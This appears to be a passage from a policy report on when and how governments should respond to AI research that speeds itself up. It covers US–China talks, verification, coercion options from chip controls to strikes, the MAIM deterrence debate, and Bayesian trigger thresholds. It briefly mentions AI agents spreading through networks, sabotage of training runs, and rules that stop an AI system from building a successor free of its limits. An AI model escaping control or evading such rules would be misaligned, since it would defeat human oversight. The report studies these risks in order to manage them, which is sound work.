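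Some critics object to the people making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently ahead of its competitors. A limit that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve that lead.

### China's objections

China raises a similar objection about countries. Amodei's September essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

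Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run *Global Times* were more specific. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation but was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

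These criticisms concern chips and American motives, not whether to limit self-improving AI. The nearest thing to an official position is Xi Jinping's statement in September that the technology must develop under human control, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The article contrasts his tone with that of Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If those statements reflect what the two leaders believe, they do not yet have the shared estimate of the danger that the RAND model requires.

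Amodei's combination of chip controls and cooperation makes some sense because export controls slow China without needing its consent or inspectors in its laboratories, so they offer some protection if talks fail. But the controls make an agreement worth less to China. In the earlier example, a country with a 20% chance of coming first would value mutual caution at 36 points, compared with 60 if the odds were even. Negotiators may have to choose between keeping the controls and offering to relax them in return for limits they can verify.

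### Talks between the United States and China

Official talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with communication rather than limits. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

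An acceleration might not count as an incident, because it would involve no malfunction or attack. Unless the two governments add it to the list of incidents, they could have a working hotline and no reason to use it.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His stated reason illustrates the leader's problem in the RAND example.

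Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Planners should treat this report as unconfirmed until either government publishes terms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

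### The call by heads of state

Other governments want a larger role. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

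That last phrase comes close to an international trigger, but the leaders named no threshold, and the action is only a meeting. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the signatories have little direct control over the companies most likely to cross such a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called the statement an excellent first step and asked for further action. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until researchers have made it safe. He also wants more investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

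### Why verification sets the lead time

In all of the RAND games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Verification gives it grounds to believe its rival won't. Two governments could sign an agreement within days, but it would change little until each could check that the other was complying.

Large data centers are fairly easy to detect today because satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the biggest sites use as much electricity as a city. Counting chips is less reliable because they may have been smuggled to an undeclared place, or a company may rent them in another country and use them remotely. Amodei has called for action against both smuggling and remote access.

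Outsiders cannot tell from a building or its electricity supply whether the chips inside are serving customers, training a new model or running thousands of automated researchers. An agreement on automated research depends on this distinction. The problem also gets worse as software improves. If software becomes 16 times more efficient, a secret project can do the same work with a sixteenth of the chips.

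Inspectors could get this information by working inside the companies or by using hardware that securely reports what chips are doing. Embedded evaluators are the quicker option. Anthropic committed to them in September and had begun working with them by November, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps at other American companies. Admitting a rival country's inspectors would be much harder, because they could learn how to build the models they had come to check. The hardware might reveal less, but engineers still have to develop it, experts on both sides have to test whether anyone can tamper with it, and companies have to install it on a very large number of chips. Brakel doesn't say when it might be ready.

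The table gives rough times for each part of the work, using the nearest precedents.

| Step | Nearest precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Open talks and agree on a channel | US–China talks, September to November 2026 | At least 2 months, without any announced limit on research |
| Place evaluators inside a company | Anthropic, September to November 2026 | About 2 months, with a willing company |
| Measure the pace of research | METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks, with the company's help |
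| Develop and install verification hardware | Still at the investment stage | Probably years |

The first three steps, done one after another, take about six and a half months, not counting the time to negotiate the limit. This estimate assumes Chinese and American companies would cooperate as readily as Anthropic did. An agreement that depends on new hardware would arrive too late under most of the faster forecasts.

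Governments can respond faster if they agree on terms before research accelerates. RAND proposed contingency frameworks for US–China cooperation in May 2026, four months before the first official dialogue. A contingent agreement could specify what sign would activate it, who would measure that sign, and what each side must then do. Governments could also put evaluators and test equipment in place in advance, while the reward for cheating is still fairly small.

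The first such commitment could be a promise to notify the other side through the incident channel when a company's acceleration factor passes an agreed value. But a rival would also learn from the notice that it is falling behind, which might lead it to race. The sender would therefore need to have promised some accompanying restraint beforehand, such as a delay before using its newest model in research, and the rival would need a way to verify the delay.

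## Using coercion against a rival's AI program

If a rival refuses to limit its AI research, or nobody can check whether it has, a government may try to slow that research without the rival's consent. The best evidence of an acceleration in AI research so far comes from Anthropic, an American company, so for now China may have more reason to consider coercion than the United States does. American writers mostly discuss what the United States might do to China, but anyone designing an American trigger also has to consider what China might do to the United States.

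### Options from chip controls to military attack

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who works at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), ranks the ways China might attack American AI development, from cyberattacks up to nuclear detonations. He uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more violent options, and that how far it would go depends on how convinced its leaders are of the danger.

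The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that US officials hold an exercise to work out when and how Washington could intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank also suggested military strikes, a proposal that critics widely called reckless. Data centers have already become military targets, since Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

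| Option, from mildest to most severe | Intended effect | Sign that would justify it, according to the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Slow the growth of the rival's computing power | None; the United States has used them since 2022 |
| Wider economic sanctions | Put pressure on the rival's government | No particular sign |
| Theft of the technology | Close the gap | The rival has built AGI first |
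| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers | Delay the project | A bid for dominance, often taken to mean research that speeds itself up |
| Covert physical sabotage or killing of researchers | Delay it for longer | The same, with greater conviction |
| Missile strikes on data centers and power supplies | Destroy the project's computing power | The rival is close to AGI |
| Nuclear attack | Destroy electronics and power grids over a wide area | No stated sign; leaders would have to fear for their state's survival |

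None of these signs has a defined measure. CNAS treats "one state is on the cusp of AGI" as a distinct phase of the competition, but says the phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

### Chip controls as a response to acceleration

The United States introduced sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 (The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*). According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, it did so because it expected advanced AI to need more and more computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips, and experts estimate that training a model could take millions by 2030.

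Automated research strengthens this reasoning, because AI researchers, as well as their experiments, then run on chips. A country with the same software as its rival but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. The difference in computing power is already large. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

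The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap might have been smaller without the controls. Neither figure covers unreleased models, which automated research would improve first.

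Tightening chip controls after an acceleration begins would achieve little at first, because the rival keeps the chips it already has. Suppose its stock would have doubled in a year, but a perfectly enforced ban stops all growth. After three months the rival has 16% fewer chips than it would have had, and after a year it has half as many. If its software becomes four times better in seven or eight months, as in the growth model's worked cases, the rival can still do far more research than before the ban. Chip controls therefore work better as a standing policy than as an emergency response.

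### The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would deter such bids. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous actors, and staying competitive in AI.

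A rival would have reason to act whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI, because a controlled AI could give that state overwhelming power over everyone else and an uncontrolled one could threaten every country. Hendrycks and colleagues thought MAIM already described the situation between the great powers, and wanted governments to make that situation more stable. Delaney separates these two claims, since MAIM could be a correct prediction and still be a bad policy.

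The argument depends on four premises:

1. States can see that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and they understand the threat to themselves.
2. They can disable the project, or at least delay it seriously.
3. The rival believes that they would do so.
4. They act before the rival's AI is strong enough to stop them.

Whether a state uses coercion against a rival's AI program depends on signs that the rival is automating AI research. Companies start large training runs all the time, so a state cannot treat each one as a bid for dominance. A small lead becomes dangerous only if it grows, and automated research could make it grow because each advance would speed up the next.

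In the growth model, the leader's advantage depends heavily on the strength of that feedback. Suppose two countries automate their research six months apart, starting with equally good software, and each takes four months to double its software quality for the first time. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be.

| Months after the leader automates | Doublings shorten | Doublings stay equal | Doublings lengthen |
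|---|---|---|---|
| 6, when the rival automates too | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

After six months the leader's software is about three times better in every case, so the size of the gap does not show whether it will grow. A year later the leader's software is either more than 11 times better or less than two times better. Waiting to find out might leave a rival too weak to respond, but attacking at six months might start a war over a lead that was about to shrink. In practice the trailing country could also narrow the gap by copying methods or stealing model weights, but having fewer chips would widen it.

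### Whether China would notice a takeoff

Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough, especially in its early stages, for China to detect. If it took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A much faster explosion could catch China unprepared, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Forecasts of the warning time range from about two months to no deadline at all, so an explosion lasting months to years is plausible but far from certain.

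China also has strong intelligence services, and Delaney doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to keep them out. But he gives several reasons why China might still miss the danger. An unexpected breakthrough could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not take the signs seriously. Even with a perfect view of current research, China would not know what a completely new technology would do.

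METR was uncertain even with Anthropic's cooperation, and a spy who could read the company's internal data would face the same uncertainty. In Smith and colleagues' "Two Moonshots" exercise at RAND, a leading American company asked for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI. Participants had to judge whether technical claims about Chinese and American progress were true, and they wanted the government to be much better able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

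China would probably notice that American research had sped up, but would have much more trouble telling whether the speed-up would compound. It would need to know that before deciding to attack.

### Whether China would read it as a threat

Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would no longer be a great power. The American lead could grow quickly once AI did the research, and the United States could use that lead to interfere with Chinese AI and build up economic and military superiority.

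Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that AGI would let the United States dominate China. To do so safely, the United States would have to disable nearly all of China's nuclear weapons before China noticed. China can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and a partly successful attack could leave it with dozens of warheads for retaliation. CNAS adds that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable.

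CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides the American one. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. This outlook makes an early attack less likely, but it could change quickly if American companies and officials began announcing that recursive self-improvement had arrived.

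### Whether sabotage would work

The best-known critique of MAIM is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In Mazarr's summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a research program is hard to believe.

Delaney collects answers to MAIM's critics, drawing partly on a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, so an attacker might not need to hit all of it. The United States could move its AI work to hardened underground sites or spread training over many locations, but this would be very slow and expensive, and China could catch up in the meantime. China might also corrupt American training runs, or only claim to have done so, and the United States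 would then hesitate to trust its own models with military tasks.

Cyberattacks are the most usable of these methods, because states already carry them out against each other. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes, however, that they have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. More capable AI agents might ease the shortage of experts, but they could also help defenders.

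Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American development by at least six months. That is about twice China's present lag in public models, so even a temporary disruption could matter. But sabotage gets harder as automated research progresses, because more efficient software lets a project continue with fewer chips, and the attacker then has to destroy nearly all of its chips to stop it. A state that believes in MAIM therefore has a reason to attack early, when the evidence is weakest.

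### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The United States might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. China would also fear American retaliation, particularly if Washington had publicly promised it, and might prefer to stay close behind the United States in AI rather than risk a war.

China could make its threat more convincing by starting with a limited cyberattack, which would leave time to negotiate before any missile strikes. China could also offer to slow its own AI research if the United States did the same. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate, but a mutual slowdown might be acceptable to an American public that cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

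If China did expect disempowerment, Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that it would carry out serious attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplying these by the 70% chance that China expects disempowerment gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains American AI (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). Lowering all three figures by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising them by ten gives 39%.

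The same figures also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). If China did attack, the chance of the United States backing down, as MAIM's supporters want, would be only 60%. These are one analyst's rough judgments, but a policy that relies on such odds is dangerous when both sides have nuclear weapons.

### A red line that nobody can see

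AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event. Rehman and colleagues object that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and Delaney agrees that even recursive self-improvement is not a clear one. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

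Uncertainty about where the line is can still deter a rival. Delaney compares this to Russian aircraft flying near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew that nothing would happen. Small attacks could also show where the line is.

The comparison with aircraft has two weaknesses. Both sides can see on radar where an aircraft is, so they disagree only about what it is allowed to do, but in AI research they may also disagree about what is happening. Gradual warnings also take time. If American AI research were doubling the quality of its software every few months, two rounds of sabotage and negotiation could use up much of the period in which sabotage still worked.

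Mazarr also argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore encourage it to hurry and to hide its work. Rehman and colleagues warn that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could produce a hair-trigger balance. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on being ready to strike first. Nuclear deterrence was stable because both sides could retaliate after being hit, which made striking first pointless.

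RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to reach a similarly bleak result. Its simplest model is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons from AGI, repeated rounds of play, or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. The result depends on payoffs the modeler chose, so it shows how a sabotage race could arise but not how likely one is.

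### Why a weak sign may still provoke an attack

Leaders act on their beliefs about the future, which depend only partly on measurements. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. An acceleration factor of 1.9 might worry such leaders more than a factor of 3 would worry leaders who expected research to run into bottlenecks.

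Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may make pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it may discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is.

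Which effect is stronger probably depends on timing. Uncertainty is a good reason to wait if another six months would give a clearer picture with little downside, but it becomes a reason to act now if leaders think they will lose the ability to respond within that time. A government can therefore face strong pressure to attack on evidence far weaker than it would need to justify a war.

Such beliefs shaped American policy before anyone had measured an acceleration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. Together, these ideas seemed to imply that the United States had to do everything possible to stop China from getting there first. Chinese leaders who adopted the same ideas could conclude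 that they had to do everything possible to stop the United States.

A weak sign could currently look stronger from abroad. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a foreign analyst might assume the worst about what was missing. Foreign governments may also treat company research as state research. Patell and Guest cite a study which found that Chinese military researchers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

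American emergency measures could look threatening to China. The US government might move officials into AI companies, lock down model weights and bring in military cyber units only to understand and contain a danger. But Chinese leaders could reasonably see the same steps as preparation for using a new AI system against China.

### Restraint and reassurance

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest think this deserves more examination. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such a use of power "trampling".

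A rival would have reason to doubt American promises. A promise that binds the United States today might not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, because losing money or reputation would then matter much less. American intentions could also change, because new people took office or because the same people became more ambitious once dominance was possible. An aggressive government would have every reason to make the same promises as a restrained one and break them later.

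A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts the danger. It will fear being trampled only if it believes that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it. A rival might, for instance, attack if it put the chance of being trampled above 10%.

| Rival's belief | If it is sure of the first two points | If it gives each of them 50% |
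|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the United States would use its superiority | 50% chance of being trampled | 12.5% |
| 25% chance, after American reassurance | 25% | 6.3% |

The same reassurance prevents an attack only in the uncertain case. A rival that expects to catch up may also need reassurance for only a few years. One reason to start early is that an acceleration visible to everyone would remove the first two doubts and leave only the hardest one to address.

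Patell and Guest distinguish measures that create consequences for breaking a promise from measures that make it difficult or impossible to violate other countries' sovereignty. A public pledge to respect that sovereignty is an example of the first kind, and writing into an AI system's governing instructions that it must not help overthrow foreign governments would be an example of the second. Delaney adds that the system would also have to block attempts to build a successor without this rule. He thinks such commitments could help somewhat, but finds it hard to imagine the United States truly binding itself in advance. Another country would also need a way to check that the instructions were real.

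Mazarr's alternative to MAIM starts with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programs. He would back these up with better intelligence, continued investment in AI so that neither side fell decisively behind, and, above all, resilience. Each country would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare society to withstand attacks, so that nobody could gain much by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict through resilience, without disrupting American technological progress.

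Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps. If he is right, there will be no single moment when anyone is tempted to attack. But if research accelerates sharply, there may be too little time to build the resilience the plan calls for, and neither side could be confident of keeping up with the other.

Resilience also conflicts with transparency. Hidden, dispersed and well-guarded data centers are harder to destroy, but they make it harder for a rival to see that nothing alarming is going on. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of security, so that rivals could keep watching and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Weaker security would be a bad choice for a government whose models were speeding up research, because it would leave the weights open to theft by anyone.

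Research on verification avoids much of this conflict, and Delaney considers it worthwhile whether or not one supports MAIM. If a rival could check what a data center was doing without learning how to build its models, the owner could protect the weights and still offer reassurance. Until such methods exist, a government can at least explain its emergency measures before taking them. It could use the incident channel to tell the rival which steps are meant to contain the danger, and visibly exclude offensive military units from those steps.

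## Setting the trigger: warning time, response time and false alarms

A designer should start with the action, because the action determines how long the response takes and how much a false alarm costs. The work then runs in this order:

1. Name the action precisely enough that an official could start it the next morning. "Send a team of specialists into each leading AI company" is precise enough, and "increase oversight" is not.
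2. Find the response time by adding up the time to measure the sign, disclose it, decide and carry out the action.
3. Subtract the response time from the warning time. If nothing is left, the government has to speed up the response, pick a faster action or begin without waiting for a sign.
4. Choose a sign that appears early enough and that officials can obtain even if a company would rather not share it. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so it helps to have a second sign in reserve.
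5. Set the value at which the action begins, low enough to leave time and high enough to keep false alarms tolerable.
6. Name one official who decides, a deputy and a deadline.
7. Say when the action lapses and what evidence would extend it.

### Subtracting the response time

Suppose the action is to send in the team of specialists. An independent reading can take months. METR published its review of Anthropic's models of 15 July on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. METR (2026) had published its review of the company's February risk report on 8 May, 10 to 14 weeks later, so the delay in November was not unusual.

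Sixteen weeks is about 3.7 months, and hiring outside experts takes another three to six months. The table shows the months left if the consequence arrives 6, 12 or 36 months after the sign first becomes observable. All three are within the range of current forecasts.

| Months until the consequence | Left after the review | Left after the review and then hiring | Left if hiring starts on the first day |
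|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | None; the team is 0.7 to 3.7 months late | 0 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 2.3 to 5.3 | 6.0 to 8.3 |
| 36 | 32.3 | 26.3 to 29.3 | 30.0 to 32.3 |

With 12 months of warning, the government has about two to five months left for officials to make a decision and the team to do its work. With 6 months, the team arrives too late, while with 36, officials can wait for several more readings.

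Preparation helps most when the warning time is shortest. If evaluators already inside the company could report in four weeks, and specialists with clearances could start two weeks later, a government with six months of warning would have more than four months left.

The warning time is the least certain number in this calculation. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for US intelligence for three decades, thought the timing of an attack was often the hardest thing to judge. She noted in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) that an attacker can change the date and can hide it more easily than a military buildup. An AI training run can also start later or earlier than planned. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation for several dates and prepare for an early one.

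Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or about to start. A trigger based on the automation of AI research has to provide strategic warning, because only tactical warning is possible once AI agents are spreading through the world's networks, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

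### Turning the response time into a threshold

If a sign grows at a steady rate, a designer can work back from the level at which the action must be complete:

threshold = level of the sign by which the action must be complete / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants the team in place before AI reaches a time horizon of 167 hours, or one work month. Review and hiring take 6.7 to 9.7 months, and by METR's measure the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The trigger would therefore need to be set at 46 hours with the fastest hiring, or 26 hours with the slowest. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November, so the 26-hour trigger would already have fired. The 167-hour level is only an example, since nobody has shown that danger begins there.

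If an acceleration cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the threshold would have to be between 4 and 13 hours, a range AI passed some time ago. A designer who assumes the present pace will therefore set the threshold too high for an acceleration, which is the case that matters.

### How likely the danger has to be

A low threshold leaves more time but produces more false alarms. Whether they are worth tolerating depends on what the action costs and what it achieves. Let p be the probability that the feared acceleration is coming. C is the cost of a false alarm, and B is the net benefit of acting when the alarm is true. Acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

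p > C / (C + B)

If the harm from acting on a false alarm is one-ninth of the benefit from acting on a true one, the government should act when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds 10%. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so answering a true alarm saves a net $540. Because the response costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The villagers would still be right to come if as many as 90% of his alarms were false.

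Doctors use a version of this rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. With H in place of C, the two formulas are identical. The model also covers decision-makers who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of disease. A president who gave a public false alarm twice the weight its actual harm warranted would raise the 10% threshold to 18%.

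B includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage and the action would lower its probability by ten percentage points, the action is worth 100 units before its own costs. Counting the full damage of a catastrophe instead can make almost any action seem justified.

Insisting on certainty is also a mistake, because it treats a false alarm as infinitely harmful. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planning around unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

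### How much one sign changes the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the feared acceleration is coming once a warning sign has appeared. Suppose the acceleration has a 10% chance of coming, and the sign appears in 80% of cases where the acceleration is coming and 30% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the sign appears in 80 of the 100 where the acceleration is coming and 270 of the 900 where it is not. Of these 350 alarms, 80 are true, so the sign raises the probability from 10% to about 23%.

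That probability justifies a measure with a C:B ratio of 1:9, which requires 10%, but not one with a ratio of 1:1, which requires 50%. If officials look for the sign and do not find it, the probability falls to 3%, which is too low to justify either measure.

People who start with different beliefs can still agree on some actions. In METR's pilot study, the median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The same sign would raise those medians to 40% and 19%. Both groups should then accept the 1:9 measure and reject the 1:1 measure. They would disagree about a measure with a ratio of 1:4, which requires a probability of at least 20%.

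More signs help only if they are independent. The table assumes that each has the same strength as the first.

| Evidence | Probability | Costliest measure it justifies (C:B) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials look for the sign and do not find it | 3% | About 1:32 |
| Nobody has looked yet | 10% | 1:9 |
| One sign | 23% | About 1:3.4 |
| Two independent signs | 44% | About 1:1.3 |
| Three independent signs | 68% | About 2:1 |

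Grabo used the term "false confirmation" for the common error of treating several reports from the same source as independent. Much of the evidence for an acceleration is open to this error, because it comes from Anthropic or builds on METR's estimate. Counting it as three or four independent signs would greatly overstate the probability of an acceleration.

A stricter threshold makes a single sign more convincing. Suppose a higher acceleration factor would appear in 50% of true cases and 5% of others. Seeing it would raise the probability from 10% to 53%, enough for the 1:1 measure. But it would not appear in half of the true cases, and it would appear later in the rest.

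Intelligence analysts have tested this method on past crises. Grabo describes a reanalysis of the evidence before China's major intervention in the Korean War, which put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of intervention by mid-November 1950. For the Cuban missile crisis, the odds went from more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962 to about even a week before their discovery. Such studies make the method look better than it would in a live crisis, because the people doing them do not face the same confusion. Grabo thought the main benefit was that analysts had to examine every piece of evidence and explain their disagreements, and that it hardly mattered whether the answer was 65% or 75%.

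### Staged triggers

A government should have several triggers rather than one, because weak evidence justifies only cheap measures. Early measures also speed up later ones. If the government starts hiring specialists at the first sign, they may be ready by the time stronger evidence arrives. All the values below are illustrative.

| Stage | What sets it off | Action | Assumed C:B and probability needed | Who decides | When it lapses |
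|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing preparation | Nothing | Clear and train a reserve of specialists; arrange access to company data | 1:19, or 5% | Congress and agencies, through the budget | At the yearly budget review |
| Check | A company reports an acceleration factor of 1.5, or refuses to give one | Send specialists into the company; start further hiring; tighten protection of model weights | 1:9, or 10% | Commerce secretary, within 7 days | After 6 months, unless the sign persists |
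| Pace | Outside evaluators with full access find a factor above 2 at two companies | Move computing power away from automated research at all leading companies | 1:1, or 50% | President, within 14 days | After 90 days, unless new evidence supports renewal |

The percentages express how likely the danger is, not how certain the measurement is. An evaluator could be certain that a company's factor was above 2 and still think it unlikely that progress would keep accelerating. A designer has to judge, without a historical record, how often each sign would appear if the danger were absent.

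With these settings, the check stage would have begun in late September, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5. The pace stage would not have begun, because METR's main estimate was 1.9 and covered only one company.

No stage includes an attack on a rival's AI program. If a mistaken attack did nine times as much harm as a justified one did good, the government would need to be 90% sure before attacking. If it started out 10% sure, it would need five independent signs of the strength assumed above to reach that level.

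### When companies game or withhold the sign

Once a number has consequences, the people who produce it have a reason to influence it. A company could choose easier comparisons, delay an evaluation or redefine the baseline. One sign of this would be a reading that stays just below the threshold while related measures, such as the computing power used by internal AI agents, keep rising. Another would be a late change of definition. Grabo found that simple tricks often succeed, especially if they support what the victim already believes, so officials who hope that nothing is wrong are easy to mislead.

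Redaction, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, is easier to see. A trigger can treat missing data as evidence of an acceleration. Suppose a company would withhold its figures in 60% of cases if an acceleration were coming and in 30% if not. Withholding would then raise the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 18%, which is enough to send in specialists. Treating missing data this way also gives companies a reason to disclose.

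### When officials stop believing alarms

In the example above, 77% of alarms are false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports a similar rate for tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% were false at the time of the deadly 2011 season. After a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, that year, the National Weather Service found that many residents had become complacent about the sirens.

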